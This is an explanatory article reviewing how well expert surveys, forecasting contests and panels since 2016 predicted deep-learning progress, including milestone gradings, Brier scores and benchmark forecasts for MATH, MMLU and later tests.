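# Has deep learning progressed faster than experts forecast since 2017, and what does the record imply for predictions about 2027?

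## What experts forecast around 2017, and how such forecasts are scored

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that trains large neural networks on data instead of programming their behaviour by hand. It has produced most of the field's well-known results since the early 2010s, from image recognition to the language models behind ChatGPT. For much of that time, researchers have forecast when it would gain new abilities. Enough of the forecast dates have now passed to check whether those abilities came sooner than experts expected, later, or about on time. The answer affects how much weight to give newer forecasts, some of which are for 2027.

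Until recently, nobody could tell whether deep learning had progressed faster than experts forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 surveys on the arrival of human-level AI, the first from 1972, and every collective estimate was later than 2030. But a survey run in 2016 also asked about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Respondents gave 20 of these at least even odds of becoming feasible within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026, so those forecasts can now be checked. The organisers wrote in 2017 that the near-term dates would provide evidence of how reliable the individual experts were.

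### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) invited 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, to take a survey. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 (21%) responded. The invitation left out the survey's subject, to avoid attracting people with strong views, and offered payment for about twelve minutes' work. Most respondents (82%) worked in academia. They had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for those who did not respond, and had been cited less. These differences probably biased the forecasts little, since neither seniority nor citation count predicted a respondent's dates for human-level AI.

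Respondents answered different sets of questions. Most estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group estimated when four occupations (truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher) would be automated, and then when all occupations would be. Each person was randomly assigned four of the 32 narrow tasks, or milestones, so the sample for any one task is small, and only 24 people estimated when AI would beat the best players of the video game StarCraft II.

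Respondents had to say when each milestone would become "feasible". AI Impacts, the research project that ran the survey with academic collaborators, explains in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) that a task is feasible once at least one of the richest labs "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". A task can therefore become feasible without anyone ever doing it, so the lack of a demonstration by 2026 does not by itself show that a forecast failed. When Zhang and colleagues repeated many of the questions in 2019, they changed the wording to "achieved and made public" to make grading easier.

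The pooled answers gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years, by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. They gave a 50% chance of automating truck drivers' work by 2027, retail salespeople's by 2031, surgeons' by 2053, and every occupation within 122 years, by 2138. The 77-year gap between HLMI and the automation of every occupation is hard to explain, since machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job as well. Respondents also disagreed widely. Those with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74.

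Toby Walsh put a nearly identical HLMI question to a broader group for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) and got similar medians, 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists, compared with 2057 from the machine-learning researchers. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee instead asked what share of human tasks machines could feasibly take over. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Such forecasts are nearly impossible to score because nobody keeps a list of human tasks to check them against. The 2016 milestones are easier to score because they are separate events with descriptions, which is why so much of the later argument is about them.

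In the spring of 2016, deep learning did best on tasks it could practise almost without limit. AlphaGo, a Go program from the London lab DeepMind, had just beaten the champion Lee Sedol after playing perhaps a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 games. Another DeepMind system outperformed professional testers on 47% of Atari video games, but it needed hundreds of hours of play and had trouble with games that require planning, such as Frostbite. Image classifiers often needed hundreds of examples to learn a new object, where a person needs one. In robotics, a recent success was joining single large LEGO pieces. Networks could learn to add numbers longer than any in their training data, but they learned to sort long lists only from step-by-step records that revealed much of the method. No system could yet write a short, readable sorting program in Python,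 and forecasters gave a 50% chance that one would within 8.2 years. The transformer, the network design behind later language models, did not appear until June 2017.

### Two ways of asking for a date

Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probability framing). The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-year framing). The two framings are logically equivalent, but for most tasks the fixed-year group gave later forecasts. AI Impacts published the median answers under both framings, and eight of them appear below beside the pooled figure from Grace and colleagues.

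| Task | Asked for a date: years until even odds | Asked for a probability: chance within ten years | Pooled: years until even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | 3.6 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 5.5 | 55% | 5.6 |
| Translate about as well as a fluent but untrained bilingual | 7 | 50% | 8 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 7 | 25% | 9.6 |
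| Compose and record a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 10 | 27.5% | 11.4 |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 30 | 1% | 33 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 35 | 5% | 33.8 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 50 | 5% | 43.4 |

For the school essay task, people who named a date gave 2023 as the year when the chance of success would reach 50%. People who named probabilities put the chance at 25% by 2026 and at 50% only by 2036. Across all 32 tasks, the first group's medians gave 28 at least a 50% chance within ten years, while the second group's gave only 16. The published figure of 20 falls between these because Grace and colleagues averaged the two framings. Of the first group's 28 medians, 15 are exactly ten years, a round number that few people can have meant precisely.

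*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found the gap again in a 2023 survey, where the forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away under one framing and 34 under the other. The researchers do not know which framing is more accurate. Grading only the 2016 answers given under one framing can therefore make the same experts look bold or cautious, depending on which framing is chosen.

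### Reading and scoring a forecast

Three pairs of dates and probabilities are enough to sketch a curve that rises from 0 towards 100% and gives, for every date, the probability that the event has happened by then. For the laundry question, the median fixed-probability answers were two years for a 10% chance, 5.5 years for 50% and ten years for 90%. Treated as one person's forecast, these answers give a 10% chance of success by mid-2018, a 40% chance between then and the end of 2021, another 40% between then and mid-2026, and 10% for later or never. The median forecast is the date at which the curve crosses 50%, so the forecaster sees an even chance that the event will not have happened by then. Success in 2024 would have come after the median but between the 10% and 90% points, while success in 2030 would have fallen in the final 10%.

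Reading a forecast this way also accounts for near misses. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks, a year ahead, that an event is very likely by 7 July, and it happens on 14 July. Scoring the forecast only on 7 July makes it wrong, even though the curve was just a week off.

Grace and colleagues fitted a curve, which the respondents never saw, to each person's three points, and then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The group median they report is the year in which that average reaches 50%. Other researchers use "median forecast" for the middle forecaster's own date, which can differ. The fitted curves are gamma distributions, which have two adjustable parameters and so usually cannot match three points exactly. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found a respondent to the 2023 survey who had given an event a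 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve was at 99.98% by then. A gamma curve must also reach 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that something will never happen.

Poor fits of this kind average out in a large group, and Adamczewski found that more flexible curves barely changed the totals. The method of pooling forecasts can matter much more. For beating professional testers on all Atari games, the average that Grace and colleagues used reaches 50% after 8.8 years, in early 2025. Zhang and colleagues took the median of each gamma parameter across respondents and got late 2033 from the same 2016 survey, a date nearly nine years later.

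Experts in a subject are not necessarily good at forecasting it. Grace and colleagues cite a long-term study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, though they hoped that the regularity of many technical trends and the averaging of many guesses would help in AI. Forecasts therefore need to be scored. One measure is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur, and about half of all events arrive before the forecaster's median dates. Good forecasters should therefore have expected some of the 20 milestones with even odds inside ten years to be late, and a few of the other 12 to be early. The 32 milestones are also not 32 separate tests, because many depend on the same underlying advances. One unexpectedly good or bad decade would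 shift a large part of the list together.

The usual single measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose someone makes three forecasts:

- 90% on an event that happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
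- 70% on an event that does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49
- 20% on an event that does not happen: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The sum is 0.54 and the score 0.18. Lower scores are better, and a perfect record scores 0. A person who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so 0.18 is better than knowing nothing, even with one large error. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still score poorly. Someone who gives 50% to every event on a list, half of which then occur, is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, because they gave the events that occurred the same probability as those that didn't. Scores also depend on how hard the questions were, so they can be compared fairly only between people who answered the same ones.

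The fixed-year answers from 2016 go straight into the formula, since "within ten years" meant by 2026. For the fixed-probability answers, a grader first has to read the 2026 probability off the fitted curve. In both cases, the grader must also enter a 1 for each event that happened and a 0 for each that didn't. Forecasters call this judgement resolution, and it is often the hardest part when a question uses a word like "feasible".

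### The record since 2017

Several other kinds of forecast have appeared since. Zhang and colleagues in 2019, and AI Impacts in 2022, 2023 and 2024, put much the same survey questions to new samples; *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 survey. Tournaments and standing panels collect forecasts from both subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in earlier, mostly geopolitical contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* draws on one of these. In yearly benchmark surveys, participants predict scores on standard AI tests for the end of the same year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the 2025 round, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* opened the next. Some individuals have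 also published dated predictions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, posted a list on 1 January 2018 and has graded it every year. Others have written scenarios that set out future events as a continuous, dated story, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025.

People who have reviewed this record disagree on whether AI progressed faster than the experts forecast, more slowly, or at about the pace they forecast.

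## The case that experts judged the pace about right

Two people checked the 2016 milestones in the first half of 2023, and both found that AI had met about as many as the experts had expected. This is the best evidence that experts judged the pace correctly. The main evidence against that view comes from later surveys in which new panels answered the same questions.

### Ten milestones met, about nine expected

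Patrick Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded all 32 milestones in February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey. The survey counted a task as feasible up to a year before a lab achieved it, so he compared what AI systems had publicly done by then with the probabilities the experts had given for 5.5 years after the survey. He used only the forecasts of respondents who had named dates, since the others had given probabilities for 2026 and later.

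Levermore judged that AI had met ten milestones, and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. The ten were winning at poker, grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting very long lists, writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech, generating a video from a photograph, explaining its moves in a game, and answering three types of question. The experts' median answers implied a total between 6 and 17. Levermore estimated a probability for each milestone by eye and added these to get an expected total of about nine.

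| Chance the experts gave for 5.5 years after the survey | Milestones | Met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

To calculate a Brier score, he rounded each probability down to the last one the experts had given. If they gave a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he used 10% for any time in between, although their forecast curve would have risen above that. The score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50% and an average of 0.33 for guessing at random.

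He then tested whether the experts would have done better by expecting faster or slower progress. Dates 1.2 times later would have scored 0.25, and dates 1.5 times later 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures). Dates 1.2 times sooner would have scored 0.24, and dates 1.5 times sooner 0.29. Every shift made the score worse, so Levermore concluded that the experts had been fairly accurate about the overall speed. He suggested trusting other forecasts slightly less if they predicted progress more than 1.5 times faster or slower than the experts did.

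This is the experts' best result, but rounding exaggerates the differences. Thirteen of the 32 milestones had a 10% date exactly five years after the survey, so even a small delay pushes all 13 past the cut-off. Drawing straight lines between the experts' three dates gives smoother probabilities, and the real panel then scores about 0.22, where lower is better. A panel that forecast progress 1.5 times slower would score 0.23, and one that forecast it 1.5 times faster would score 0.25. The real panel is still ahead, but by so little that it could easily be luck.

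### Which tasks would come first

Forecasters can get the total right without knowing which tasks AI will manage first. To test whether the experts knew, Levermore reassigned their dates to the milestones at random. The score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would move fastest. However, he tried only one random order, and the same rounded forecasts would score about 0.27 on average across all possible orders. The experts still did better than that, but someone who knew only that AI would meet ten of the 32 milestones, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21.

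The experts' skill was mostly in recognising the hardest tasks. Their median forecasts put four milestones at least 20 years away: translating an unknown language, writing a best-seller, matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, and proving theorems fit for top journals. AI had met none of them by early 2023. For nearer tasks, the forecast dates were almost no guide to which ones AI would have met by then. It had met four of the 11 milestones with medians of seven years or less, and six of the 15 with a median of ten years. Levermore's impression was that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the experts expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

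### A second grading

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a magazine essay from June 2023, Alexander compared each median date with the year in which, as best he could tell, AI first did the task. By his count, the experts' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. AI had missed the date by which the experts thought success 90% likely for only one task, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. The forecast for the high-school history essay impressed him most, because the median date was 2023 and he judged that AI had managed the task that year.

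Alexander's own table shows six milestones early and at least seven late, which is not quite a tie. The late ones include five that AI still had not met after their median dates and two that it met a year late. A second table in the same essay lists two of the six early milestones, transcription and the video task, as not yet achieved, which would make the count four early and seven late. With so few milestones, neither count shows a clear bias. The single miss at the 90% date is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because only three milestones had 90% dates before mid-2023.

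Alexander, like Levermore, graded only the forecasts of respondents who had named dates. AI wrote good school essays surprisingly early compared with the forecasts of respondents who had given probabilities.

### One-year forecasts from 2017

In January 2017, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published a list of predictions, most of them for the end of that year. A year later, he graded 11 of them with help from two specialists (Brundage, 2018, *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*). In the table, a game score of 100% equals a professional tester's score.

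| Prediction for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best median score across Atari games of 300–500% | 80% | True |
| Best median score across Atari games of 400–500% | 60% | True |
| Best mean score across Atari games of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True |
| Atari skill learned from a twentieth of the data an earlier system needed | 70% | True |
| Over 120% on the tasks of Labyrinth, a DeepMind test environment | 60% | True |
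| No human defeats AlphaGo in a match | 90% | True |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True |
| Over 120% on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False |
| An impressive advance in transfer learning (applying skills from one task to another) | 70% | False |
| Better-than-human speech recognition on most benchmarks | 60% | False |
| A deep-learning program in the top three of the yearly StarCraft contest | 60% | False |

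Brundage's confidence levels add up to 7.75, so he should have expected about eight of the 11 predictions to come true, and seven did. He calculated a Brier score of 0.22, which he called slightly better than chance. His calculation included an extra prediction about how the transfer-learning advance would happen, which he had said he would leave out. Without it, the score is 0.21.

All four misses were overestimates of progress. Brundage pointed out that this was partly because some of his predictions had a lower limit but no upper one, so faster progress could not prove them wrong. He did well when he extended a numerical trend, as with the Atari scores, and badly when he relied on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a field was.

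The Atari system that reached a median score of 434% used far more computing power than the earlier systems from which Brundage had drawn the trend. The best result he knew of with computing power comparable to theirs was 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist who helped with the grading, thought that all three of Brundage's Atari score predictions would have failed if computing power had been held constant. Brundage's Brier score would then have been 0.30, worse than if he had given every prediction a 50% chance. His list is therefore only weak evidence that experts judged the pace well, and its errors are on the optimistic side.

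### The same questions in 2022

The main objection to the 2016 panel's apparent success is Alexander's finding that a similar panel surveyed in 2022 did much worse. That summer, AI Impacts put the same questions to about 740 researchers who had published at the same two conferences, only 45 of whom had answered in 2016. If the first panel's results reflected real insight, the second panel should have done at least as well, since it had six more years of information.

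AI had already reached some of the milestones when the 2022 panel forecast them. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, and three judges agreed that this met the poker milestone. The panel's median date for it was 2027. Alexander reckons that by 2021 AI had also learned to group unfamiliar objects and to write a standard sorting program, both of which the panel expected in 2025.

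The panel also gave median waits of between four and ten years for five milestones that the judges decided ChatGPT met, including answering factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended, and by the survey's definition all five were already feasible when the panel answered. Respondents who saw a finished task on a list of future ones may have assumed that the question meant something harder, but these five had not yet been done, so that doesn't explain the long waits.

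By June 2023 Alexander counted nine milestones that had arrived before the 2022 panel's median dates and none that had arrived after. The second figure means little because the earliest median date was 2024, so no milestone could yet be late. A fairer test is to count the milestones that arrived before the date by which the panel gave them only a 10% chance of arriving. If the panel's forecasts for 32 milestones were well calibrated, about three should ever arrive that early. Eight had done so within a year of the survey.

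The panel also did poorly at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks. Alexander put the correlation between the predicted and actual orders at 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The panel expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but AI still had not done so.

### Stock answers

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents had no worked-out view and named a number of years that sounded reasonable. He compares this with Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which says that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. That is soon enough to interest an audience, but far enough away that nobody will ask the forecaster which line of research leads there.

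Stock answers would explain how one panel could be more accurate than the next even if both knew the same things. If experts always say "six years" about a task that seems hard but possible, a 2016 panel would predict 2022 and a 2022 panel would predict 2028. If AI first managed the task in 2023, the first panel would be off by one year and the second by five.

The forecasts look like stock answers. Of the 32 medians from 2022 in Alexander's table, 16 are exactly five years away and another six are exactly ten. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked experts when all labour would be automated, and the median answers were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance.

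If people always said the tasks were the same number of years away, the expected dates would have moved six years later between the surveys. If they had a fixed view of the future and learned nothing new, one might expect the dates to stay the same. Alexander found that the median date moved three years later. The mean moved only about one year later, because the expected dates for three tasks became earlier, by 29 years for proving publishable theorems, 24 for the Putnam contest and 14 for writing a best-seller.

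Some of the slip was reasonable, however, because a consistent forecaster has to move an event's date back when six years pass without it. If the only news by mid-2022 was that no robot could fold laundry, the 2016 panel's curve for that task would give even odds by about the end of 2024, three years later than before. The 2022 panel said 2027. For many of the tasks that the first panel had put ten years away, the new date was only a year later, which is about what a consistent forecaster might have said.

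Platt's law in its strict form does not fit the milestones. The most common answer fell from ten years in 2016 to five in 2022, which suggests that respondents had noticed some progress. They still answered in round numbers that reflected little of what AI could already do.

### The moving date for HLMI

High-level machine intelligence has not arrived, so nobody can grade the forecasts for it. But AI Impacts has asked about it in almost the same words in four surveys, and Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019, so we can see whether researchers' forecasts changed. The 2024 figures below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the latest survey.

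| Survey year | Even odds of HLMI | Years away | Even odds that every occupation can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Portfolio gives 2059 for 2022, while the 13-year drop that the organisers reported for 2023 implies 2060. The 2019 question had a somewhat lower threshold, covering most economically relevant tasks instead of all of them. Neither difference affects the pattern. The date hardly moved for six years, so the answers to this question did not fit Platt's law. It then came forward by about 18 years in less than two and a half years.

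That sudden change is a problem for the view that experts had judged the pace correctly, because forecasters who see roughly what they expected have no reason to move a date by 13 years in 14 months. The shorter-term answers moved as well. The organisers, quoted by IFLScience, said that respondents in 2023 expected 21 of the 32 milestones earlier than the 2022 panel had. Both shifts suggest that recent progress had surprised researchers as a group.

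The surveys are not perfectly comparable. In 2023 the organisers recruited from six publication venues instead of two, though they described the participants as similar. They ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. For that survey they invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people invited by mistake. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to find participants. None of this readily explains a 13-year change between 2022 and 2023.

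The wording of survey questions has affected forecasts more than any news has. The forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for automating every occupation were 77 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The HLMI date moved by 19 years over that period. Wording affected the answers even when the definition stayed the same. In 2016, people asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 40 years, while people asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

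Alexander compares this with a 2010 American poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" do so. People with firm views would have answered both questions the same way, but others formed an opinion as they read, and the wording affected it. Even so, the 2016 difference between 45 years for HLMI and 122 years for automating every occupation is very large. Adamczewski recommends combining the answers about HLMI and full automation into one forecast and showing the wide range of individual answers beside it. That would summarize the researchers' views more honestly, but it would not show which answers to believe.

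### What is left of the early accuracy

The 2016 panel's success on the milestones also depended on the date of grading. Levermore counted ten milestones as met, and by Alexander's account ChatGPT was the first to meet five of them. Had Levermore graded three months earlier, in November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, he would have found about five milestones met when the experts had expected about eight, and the experts would have looked too optimistic.

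As of early 2023, the respondents who had named dates were not far off on how many of the 32 tasks AI would manage, and they were right that the hardest four would take longer. There is much less reason to think they knew when AI would manage particular tasks. AI had managed about the same share of the tasks they expected to take ten years as of those they expected to take five, and a similar panel in 2022 could not tell which tasks were already feasible. The total may have been close because errors cancelled out, with AI managing language tasks earlier than forecast and games and robotics tasks later.

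Levermore claimed little more than this. He thought his results should move sceptics slightly towards the experts' dates, and warned that skill on near-term questions might not carry over to distant ones. AI Impacts has defended its surveys more firmly, but on other grounds. In its 2025 *FAQ*, Katja Grace argues that people underrate how robust and credible the method is because of misunderstandings. Her argument bears on whether the answers represent the field, but a survey can report AI researchers' opinions accurately even when those opinions are wrong, as many were in 2022.

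Despite his criticism, Alexander still thinks such forecasts carry some information, since a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 is low but above zero. He also cites an analysis of Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting. Metaculus forecasts on 56 yes-or-no questions about AI beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 0.88 points, compared with 1.25 points for all 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site. The smaller margin may mean that AI is harder to forecast than other subjects, or only that these particular questions were harder.

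He also argues that an improvised correction to the experts' forecasts will probably be worse than the forecasts themselves. People who expect AI soon tend to say that experts are too cautious, and people who expect it late say that experts fall for hype, but the experts have already tried to allow for such biases. This is a good reason not to adjust the 2016 forecasts on the basis of Levermore's results, which don't lean in either direction. It is a weaker defence of the 2022 forecasts, which gave each of eight milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as it did. When the organisers asked again 14 months later, researchers moved most of their dates earlier.

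## The case that progress was faster than forecast

Since 2021 several groups have forecast AI systems' scores on benchmarks, or standard tests. Most of the forecasts that have come due were too low, though some were close and a few were too high. Test scores leave less room for disagreement than questions such as whether an AI has written a good school essay. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and concluded that AI researchers, superforecasters, the public and he himself had all expected slower progress than occurred. The largest errors were on mathematics, from the earliest forecasting contest to the latest panel of forecasters.

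### The MATH and MMLU contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts on four AI benchmarks. MATH, which his own group had built, consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. Something Something v2 tests whether AI can recognise actions in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can classify pictures altered to fool it. Through Hypermind, a website that pays forecasters for accuracy, between 60 and 70 people gave probabilities for the best score any system would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years.

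| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the range to which the forecasters had given a 90% chance. The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to rise by 5.8 percentage points, and it rose by 43.4. Dividing the observed gain by the predicted gain gives a pace multiplier of 7.5, where 1 means on schedule. Only the result on altered pictures was below the forecast.

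The size of the MATH miss was partly luck. Google's Minerva model, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, appeared on the day the question closed. Had Google waited one more day, the same forecast would have been too high. The forecasts for later dates are stronger evidence that progress was faster than forecast. The forecasters predicted a best score of 21% in June 2023, 31% in June 2024 and 52% in June 2025. The June 2023 result was 69.6%, already above their forecast for 2025. Matthew Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the best score at the start of 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%.

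These forecasts had seemed bold in 2021. Steinhardt had expected slower progress, and he was startled that the crowd predicted a score above 50% on MATH by 2025. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were far too hard for AI. He suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have forecast even slower progress than he did, though nobody had recorded such predictions in advance.

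Low effort might explain part of the error, since the prize money was only about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result but almost certainly not the MATH one. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, with no limits on the range, from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026. AI reached that score in 2022.

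After this surprise, some forecasters did much better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published predictions for June 2023. The MATH result of 69.6% was at his 41st percentile, and GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was at his 66th. The median crowd forecast on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, which was too high. But Hypermind's forecasters had a median of only 72.5% on MMLU in mid-2022, and the result was again far outside their range.

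Steinhardt also checked his reasoning, and attributed about 11 points of the year's gain on MATH to GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva, and another eight to training it to write out solutions step by step. He had listed most of the possible improvements beforehand but assumed that only some would happen, and nearly all did. He had also forgotten that larger models usually come with more training data.

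### Four AI questions from the 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of these concerned what AI could do. Three were about scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the outcomes.

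| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these figures are the chances of progress at least as fast as what occurred, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50% over many questions. Across four independent questions, they would average 24.6% or less about one time in 25, and 9.7% or less about one time in 1,000. But like the 2016 milestones, these four questions were not independent, because the same few language models drove progress on all of them.

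Some participants made their first forecasts without taking Minerva into account, and at that stage the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, and one participant cited Steinhardt's first results as a reason not to underestimate progress. The experts' final median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, compared with 31% in the Hypermind contest a year earlier, but this was still too low.

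The same people expected too much of climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain why they underestimated AI progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts' median forecast had been 0.60 million and the superforecasters' 0.32 million.

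### The AI Digest survey for 2025

One large group of forecasters came close on most benchmarks. At the start of 2025, 421 people predicted that year's results in a survey by the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the scores at the end of the year.

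| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

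On RE-Bench, a score of 0 is the performance of the model's starting code and 1 is a baseline set by human experts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13, but on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thought other new models might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was a little low.

Some starting scores were out of date within weeks because OpenAI's o3 raised the record to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath around the time of the survey. Starting from o3's scores instead leaves the multiplier for FrontierMath at 1.0 but lowers the one for SWE-bench from 0.8 to 0.6. Several respondents had argued that AI companies were training specifically for SWE-bench and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was puzzled that the result was not closer to 90%.

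Many respondents underestimated scores on Cybench, a hacking test. Few of them extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of attracting scrutiny.

The largest error was on revenue. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The correct combined figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

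Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, but it did. They gave a 60% chance that it would raise the rating for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and it raised both. However, they expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

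This survey is the best evidence that people could foresee the pace of benchmark progress a year ahead. But Epoch AI judged that the respondents were probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else. If this group was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue, people with more typical views would probably have been too low on both.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's next project recruited more conventional experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists who have answered surveys about once a month since June 2025. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, can win prizes for accuracy, and spent a median of 44 minutes on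 each early survey. For most numerical questions, they give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates, which makes it possible to tell a narrow miss from a wide one.

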